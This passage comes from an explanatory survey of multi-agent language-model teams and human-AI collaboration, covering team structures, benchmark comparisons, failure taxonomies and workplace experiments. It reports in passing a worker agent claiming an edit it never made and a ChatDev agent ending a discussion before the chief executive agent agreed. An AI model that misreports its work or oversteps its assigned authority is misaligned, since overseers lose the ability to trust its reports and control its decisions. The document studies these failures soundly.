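Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of this kind. The lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it outside the conversation, because the harness cuts off any conversation longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several workers, which search at the same time. Each worker evaluates its results, adjusts its next search and then returns its findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to start another round. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

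A user might ask for the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The lead agent can give each worker a few companies, because looking up one company's board doesn't depend on the results for another. Other tasks are harder to divide, and the lead agent can also start too many workers. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 for a simple question. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's prompt, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and two to four workers for a direct comparison.

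A lead agent's instructions to its workers leave out some of the context it has. When the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that a worker needs a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its part of the task.

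A worker also receives its brief without the authority to change it. The worker studying 2021 might find signs that the user meant a later shortage, but it can't redefine the question. In the system Anthropic described, the lead agent couldn't redirect any worker until the whole batch had finished, and the workers couldn't coordinate with one another in the meantime. An agent can also overstep its authority by making a decision that belongs to another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in ChatDev, a simulated software company whose staff are language models, the product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed.

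When the workers report back, the lead agent sees their conclusions but little of the work behind them. In one software team, a worker assigned to search the code also worked out how to fix the bug. It reported only where the relevant code was, so the planner began looking for a fix the worker had already found. In another case, a worker reported an edit it had never made, which the lead agent could have caught only by opening the file. Matching claims to sources, as the last agent in Anthropic's system does, helps catch invented claims, but it doesn't show that the sources are right or that the workers read the best ones.

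### Hierarchies, pipelines, discussions and message boards

A lead agent with workers is a *hierarchy*, which can have more levels if workers start their own workers. In a *pipeline*, each member passes its output to the next. In a *peer discussion*, members read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Members can also share a *message board*, much like the blackboard in Hearsay-II, and use it to post findings or pick up work that others have posted.

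A pipeline suits work with a fixed order, but an early mistake can pass through every later stage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages' evidence had any substance. Peer discussion gives every member a chance to object, but in another case from the same paper, criticism from the other members suppressed a correct minority view.

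With a message board, a member doesn't have to know who needs its information, but the team still needs a way to decide which posts to trust and who does which job. Hearsay-II used ratings and a scheduler to do this for modules that wrote in a fixed format, whereas language models usually write free text. Real systems often mix structures. HyperAgent, a team for repairing software, combines a hierarchy with something like a message board. A planner posts subtasks to queues, and specialised workers take them from there.

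In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Hu (2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, from a list fixed in March 2026, to see which structures their developers had built.

| Structure | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No workers | 21 | 30.0% |
| Lead agent with specialised workers | 13 | 18.6% |
| Workers started by a tool call | 12 | 17.1% |
| Several levels of delegation | 9 | 12.9% |
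| Simple child sessions | 5 | 7.1% |
| Members that respond to events, with no central lead | 5 | 7.1% |
| Decentralised swarm | 4 | 5.7% |
| Pipeline | 1 | 1.4% |

Several projects seemed to let workers start further workers without limit, but their code capped the depth. Language models helped read the code, and human researchers rechecked 15 of the projects. Hu found the projects through searches, references and reputation, so the shares may not hold for agent software in general. The shares are also based on what each project's code allows, and a project that supports workers may rarely use them.

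### When a team does better than one agent

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. But teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. To show that dividing the work helps, one would have to let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

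In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: separate workers whose outputs a program joined, a lead agent with workers, peers in discussion, and a hybrid with a lead agent and some discussion between workers. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent, so +80.8 per cent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

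| Task | One agent's success rate | Separate workers | Lead agent with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Peer discussion did best on web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent). The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent.

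The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To build a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A team with a lead agent gave one worker the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two workers were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one worker could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could study the effects on its operations. No worker had to wait for the others, and the lead agent needed only their conclusions.

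Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The software repair results fit this. But on the office tasks, peer discussion improved performance even though a single agent already solved 62.9 per cent, and on the terminal tasks, a lead agent made performance worse even though a single agent solved only 34.4 per cent. The effect on which the threshold is based is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the relatedness of results from the same set of tasks. Performance is still significantly better on tasks that one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the threshold, but it doesn't show that adding agents stops helping.

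They also report that separate workers "amplify" errors 17.2 times and a team with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often the team gets the answer wrong. Separate workers failed on 63 per cent of tasks overall, only 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on about 53 per cent.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a team with a lead agent, with almost the same success rate. If the teams did use more tokens, the comparison favours them. Two of the six sets had only 20 tasks each, so individual scores there are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

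Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams at equal cost. Let A be the correct answer, C everything the team has to read, and M a worker's message based only on C. The *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, then implies that

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue, but it can't add one that the documents lacked. So if a single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, splitting the same amount of thinking among several agents gives it no new information and may lose some.

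Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, using models from three families and giving both the same thinking budget. The single agents matched or beat the teams. The theory also predicts that teams will become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team can use more computation. This fits Anthropic's experience that teams of agents did best on broad searches with more material than one context window could hold.

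*PACE* (2026) also found that teams did worse than single agents, by an average of 4.2 percentage points across 18 comparisons of two team designs at matched numbers of iterations. The gap was 1.7 points on software repairs and 6.7 points on terminal tasks, though each comparison used only 20 tasks. The one exception among the results at comparable compute was that debate and mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines several models' answers, beat *self-consistency* by 1.3 and 2.7 points. Self-consistency means asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer.

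How often teams win also depends on the baseline. In another set of results in *PACE*, teams beat a single answer from one model in 42 per cent of comparisons, but beat self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers from one model, in only 25 per cent. Both baselines used the best scores on record, which put the teams at a disadvantage, but the gap between the two percentages suggests that part of a team's advantage comes from having several attempts.

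Larger teams also spend more of their effort communicating. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a lead agent took 28, and the hybrid team took 44. When they varied the number of agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five in a team with a lead agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as more joined. Tokens per agent measure how token use is spread across the team, so a team of eight may not build the best application.

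Comparing systems at equal computing is not always the right standard, because someone who needs an answer quickly may be happy to pay for more tokens. Anthropic says that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues studied how teams fail by reading records of their work. Six experts first read 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines, and noted every kind of failure they saw. After several rounds of discussion, three annotators could apply the resulting definitions with high agreement. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which has 1,642 records from seven systems in the current version. The definitions cover 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

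| Category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); breaking the task's requirements (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); departing from an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) |
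| Checking the result | 23.5% | checking it wrongly (9.1%); checking it incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so they seem to be shares of all the failures found rather than of all the runs.

In one of the simplest examples, agents had to work out how much longer a painter will take to paint 12 rooms, at 7 hours each, if he has finished 5. Seven rooms remain, so the answer is 7 × 7 = 49 hours. The first agent reached 49, but then subtracted the 35 hours the painter had already worked and answered 14. A second agent started with 84 hours for all 12 rooms, subtracted 35 and answered 49.

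The first agent then reviewed the second agent's solution and gave its review the highest possible confidence rating. It agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours but claimed to have found a mistake in the subtraction. Its "correction" was the same calculation written differently, and its final answer was still 14. Cemri and colleagues classify this as ignoring another agent's input and checking incorrectly. The team had the right answer and a procedure for reviewing it, but nothing forced the first agent to resolve the contradiction between 49 and 14.

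Better organisation can improve a team's results without changing the underlying model. When the researchers let ChatDev's chief executive agent make the final decision, its success rate rose by a reported 9.4 per cent. Adding a check that the program met the task's overall aim raised it by 15.6 per cent. ChatDev's reviewer agents had previously approved a chess program that ran but didn't follow the rules of chess.

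The taxonomy doesn't show that these systems failed because they were teams. A single agent can also repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. The two kinds of failure that most clearly require a second agent, ignoring its input and withholding information from it, account for less than 3 per cent of the total. In a test against human experts, the model that labelled the failures missed about a quarter of those the experts had marked, and about a sixth of the failures it reported were wrong. Most of the records come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer teams may fail less often or have a different mix of failures.

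### The case for diverse teams

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that deep scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. Part of the argument relies on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution by its own method until it gets stuck. Another solver with a different method may be able to continue from there, so the group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve. A group of very able solvers who all use the same method gets stuck where any one of them would. Hong and Page proved that, on hard enough problems and under certain conditions, a diverse group can be expected to beat a group of the best individuals.

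Diversity may also stop a group from settling on an answer too soon. For decades, most researchers thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study from 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters still suspected bacteria, and in the 1980s this turned out to be right. Some members of a community can also stay close to the evidence while others try unlikely ideas, which is hard for one researcher to do at once. Singer and Garzino Demo think these advantages depend on the structure of hard problems and not on anything specifically human.

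There is little evidence so far that mixing different models improves a team. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, combining models of different strengths, sometimes from different companies. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed as peers scored 2.0 points higher, which the researchers attribute mostly to the stronger member.

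But web research with known answers is a poor test of a claim about breakthroughs. Mixing a strong model with a weak one also differs from mixing two strong models that approach a problem in different ways. Giving copies of one model different job titles may produce even less of the variety the theorem requires. Singer and Garzino Demo say that current multi-agent systems don't fully capture their idea. A fairer test would compare teams of different but equally strong models with teams of copies of one model, on open problems and with equal computing power.

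Their historical cases also leave open how such a team should work. The rival laboratories behind the discovery of DNA's structure belonged to one scientific community but didn't work under one lead. The ulcer researchers who doubted the acid theory kept their view despite the majority, whereas the correct minority in the forecasting case gave way to criticism. This suggests keeping members apart for a while, but Kim and colleagues' separate workers did badly on most tasks, probably because nobody compared their results before combining them. A diverse team seems to need both a period of separate work and a good way to test the results against one another.

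### One agent or many

The members of a team often have the same weights, but this doesn't make them one agent, just as it doesn't for separate conversations. Workers don't share a text, as the voices in one model's reasoning do. For example, the worker that studied the 2021 chip crisis couldn't see what the other two were doing.

The causal test, whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, is more useful here. Suppose a database that the workers rely on starts to return last year's figures. A worker that notices may switch to company filings, which would be some evidence that the worker is itself an agent. If it also reports the problem, and the lead agent tells the next workers to avoid the database, the team as a whole has adapted. The workers are then plausibly subagents of a larger agent. In Anthropic's system, the team could adapt this way only between rounds.

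A team that merely joins its workers' outputs has no way to do this. The other workers would go on using the database, and the final report would contain both sets of figures. Having the same weights would not prevent this. A duty to report that a goal has become impossible, like the one in joint persistent goals, would help only if the report could change what the other workers did.

The case for counting a team as many agents is strongest when its members work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures of such teams with those in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, which came from teams with a shared workspace. Some failures, such as losing a common conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Others depend on whom the agent works for, because an action that is loyal to one person can be a failure for another.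 For example, if two copies of a model negotiate a sale, the buyer's copy should not reveal the highest price the buyer would pay, though withholding that number could be a mistake in a team with one client.

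## People and AI systems working together

Suppose a doctor and an AI system check X-rays for broken bones. Like a lead agent and its workers, they have to divide the work. The system could read every image and pass only the unclear ones to the doctor, or both could read all of them. If both do, they need a rule for settling disagreements. In experiments the person nearly always makes the final decision, but a hospital could also ask a second doctor.

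A person and an AI system working together also have to settle when control passes from one to the other. If they read X-rays, an image can wait until the doctor has time for it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless car, which may have to avoid an accident before it can consult anyone. The right division of work depends on what each side does badly. If the doctor knows that the system often misses fractures in children's wrists, she can look harder at those images. The system will rarely have similar information about her, for example that she has been on duty for 14 hours.

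### When a team can beat both of its members

A team shows *complementarity* if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose the doctor is right about 80 X-rays in 100 and the system about 85. If their errors are independent, the 100 images divide up like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 17 | 3 |

The doctor and the system disagree about 29 images. If the doctor always knew whose answer to take, the team would get 97 right. If she tossed a coin each time, it would get 82.5 right on average, which is worse than the 85 the system gets alone. She improves on the system only if she corrects more errors than she introduces by overruling it. If she corrects 6 of the 12 errors she could catch and wrongly overrules the system 3 times, the team gets 85 + 6 − 3 = 88 right.

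The doctor's errors must also differ from the system's. If she is wrong about every image that the system gets wrong, the team can't exceed 85, however well she judges when to trust the system.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions of this kind for yes-or-no questions. They also analyse seven clinical cases and find what they call a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting a system that is much more accurate than they are. A more accurate system is also harder for the doctor to correct. If the system improves to 95 correct answers and the errors stay independent, she is right in only 4 of the cases it gets wrong, and she has to find them among 23 disagreements.

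When a question has more than two possible answers, a human-AI team may reach one that neither member proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore treats complementarity as more than choosing which member to rely on.

### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each result by Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The first comparison may be all that matters where law or safety rules out leaving a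 decision to a machine. Otherwise, the second result means that using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

Teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 results were for creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains routine parts that an AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments gave them separate subtasks from the start.

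The results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI again 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. People who know birds can probably also tell when the AI has misidentified one, whereas people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling it.

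These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, very few of which were in the earlier set.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

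The newer kind of AI has not changed the basic pattern. The figures don't show that teams have become worse, because the margins of error overlap. In both comparisons, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those studies may also differ in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison is less certain than the first because only 171 results included a score for the AI working alone.

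A study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, helps explain why it is so hard for people and an AI system together to outperform the better of the two. They gave GPT-5-mini and over 420 people, recruited online, questions about science, long texts and whether someone was being deceptive. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The researchers then chose between the person's and the model's answers according to how confident each was. This gave 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than the model alone, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Specialists would probably have corrected more of its errors.

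*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that, on 3,957 questions, groups of people were right and the AI wrong 12.7 per cent of the time. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would therefore have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3 per cent to 78.0 per cent, but none of the methods the paper tested achieved this consistently. Choosing perfectly between people and either Sonnet or Gemini would also have scored higher than choosing perfectly between the two models, which suggests that the models share some mistakes that people don't make.

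People's and AI models' errors don't always differ enough for a team to beat both members. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models' errors on real forecasting questions don't naturally meet its conditions for such a gain. Prompts designed to make the models err in different places from people had little effect.

### Experiments at work

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day developing product ideas for their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the ideas.

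| Who did the work | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI | Share of solutions rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The AI also seemed to supply some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs with AI produced the most solutions in the top tenth, but they were not significantly better than pairs without AI on either measure.

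Each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for those with AI. The final results were still better with AI because its users had better ideas to choose from.

The experiment doesn't show complementarity, because the researchers never had the AI do the task alone. In many of the final texts, more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI, so it might have done nearly as well without the participants. The participants given AI also had an hour's training in using it, and the results don't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training.

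In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements in a shared workspace, where the agent could chat, edit text and choose or generate images. People with an AI partner each made 50 per cent more ads than people with a human partner. Given the total of 11,024 ads, this works out to about 5.8 ads per person with an AI partner and 3.9 per person with a human partner, so two people together still made more ads than one person with an AI.

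Raters scored the text of the human-AI teams' ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the advertised report. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks, but the effect was too small to give human-AI teams a clear lead.

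This experiment also took place in 2024 and had no condition in which a person or the AI worked alone. Neither study can show what people gain from 2026 models.

Average gains can also hide losses for some workers. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service staff an AI assistant. They answered faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. The weakest staff gained most, while the best did worse, apparently because the assistant interrupted their work. These top performers spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly, and more of their customers had to ask again.

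### Relying too much and too little

*Overreliance* means following an AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means ignoring it when it is right. In the X-ray example, the doctor relies too much if she reads an image correctly and then changes her answer to match the system's mistake. She relies too little if she misreads an image and keeps her answer despite the system's correct one. She may do both, so raising or lowering her trust in every case will reduce one error and increase the other. To do better than the system, she needs help that makes her trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

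Explanations don't reliably have this effect. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This may just mean that explanations persuade people to agree. If the doctor accepted all the system's answers, her score would rise from 80 to 85, but the team would never score higher than the system alone.

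One of Xu and colleagues' experiments fits this interpretation. On questions where the model had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, which beat the model's 37.7 per cent by less than one question out of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was correct. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance. People mostly improved by accepting good advice and rarely caught bad advice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people with assistance even corrected fewer of the model's errors than people without it.

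Showing people a model's confidence can help only if that confidence tracks accuracy, and GPT-5-mini's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts the model was least sure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on looking up facts, but didn't improve it on detecting deception. The parts seem to have covered the topic of a conversation, while the signs of deception lay in the conversation as a whole.

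Some methods have worked better. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations or interfaces reduced overreliance by encouraging people to think critically about the AI's answer. For instance, the doctor might have to record her own reading before she sees the system's. But those experiments usually involved narrow tasks and weaker AI.

Skill in using AI matters too. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either ordinary resources or a language model. How much people gained from the model depended on how well they could draw out, filter and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Giving people a map of the subject's concepts made their results more even.

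Training people in how to think about AI may work better than prescribing each step. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of a large retailer who all had the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a fixed procedure for using it together produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who used it as they liked. When employees learned to treat the AI as a "thought partner", the best documents got better. Neither result shows whether people became better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

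### Feeling in control

A person's *sense of agency* is her feeling that she causes an action and its effects. Psychologists ask people about it directly, or have them judge how close together in time an action and its result were. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Ju and Aral, measured related things instead.

At Procter & Gamble, people with AI reported more enthusiasm and energy after the task than people who worked alone without it. They were also 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top tenth, although their solutions were better on average. To explain why they chose ideas less well, *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that people may not make an idea fully their own when an AI has helped to develop it. That could also explain their low expectations. But doubting the quality of work is different from feeling that one didn't do it, since someone can be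 sure that she alone wrote a report and still think it is bad.

In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner directly edited the ad text 73 per cent less than members of human pairs, but sent 56 per cent more messages. They still shaped the ads, mostly by giving instructions. Ju and Aral surveyed participants afterwards on whether they thought their partner was an AI, but not on whether they felt in control of the result. Editing less doesn't necessarily weaken a person's sense of agency, since a manager can feel responsible for work that she only directed.

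### Tool or teammate

Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this without outside control. Dung's scales also treat agency as a matter of degree in several respects. In Chai and Railton's account, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room counts as an agent that has these capacities to a low degree.

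Most current AI agents get their final goals from people and choose only the means. Chai and Railton think this makes them useful, because a taxi passenger wants to name a destination, not every turn. But the passenger gives up control over whatever the car decides, so Chai and Railton see autonomy as a source of both the benefit and the risk. They expect that AI agents could learn to use people's choices to infer what they believe and want, which would help people and agents work together. People may find it harder to understand AI agents, which don't share their bodies or evolutionary history. Chai and Railton therefore want researchers to test people and AI systems together as well as the systems alone.

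Others object to treating machines as teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build AI systems as powerful tools under human control, because machines are not people, and people remain responsible for how they use them. On this view, calling a program a teammate encourages users to expect judgement and loyalty from it, and encourages designers to give it decisions that a person should make.

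Dell'Acqua and colleagues called AI a "cybernetic teammate" because, in their experiment at Procter & Gamble, it provided some of the benefits of a human colleague. But a tool can replace a colleague without being a teammate, as a forklift does when it lets one person move what used to take several. Unlike a forklift, a language model can object to a plan or propose another, but the experiment didn't test how much of the gain came from this.

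How people talk to an AI provides some evidence for the tool view. In Ju and Aral's study, human-AI teams with a larger share of messages about the task produced better ads, and those with a larger share of friendly or emotional messages produced worse ones. In human pairs, friendly messages were associated with more ads. People chose how to write their messages, so the style may not have caused these differences. Employees who learned to see AI as a thought partner wrote better documents, which seems to support the opposing view. The two findings are compatible, though, because people can ask an AI for objections and alternatives without trying to befriend it.

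The doctor's control depends more on what the system may do without her than on whether she calls it a tool. If it only marks suspected fractures, she can check every image herself. If it also sends home the patients whose X-rays look clear, she never sees the fractures it misses.
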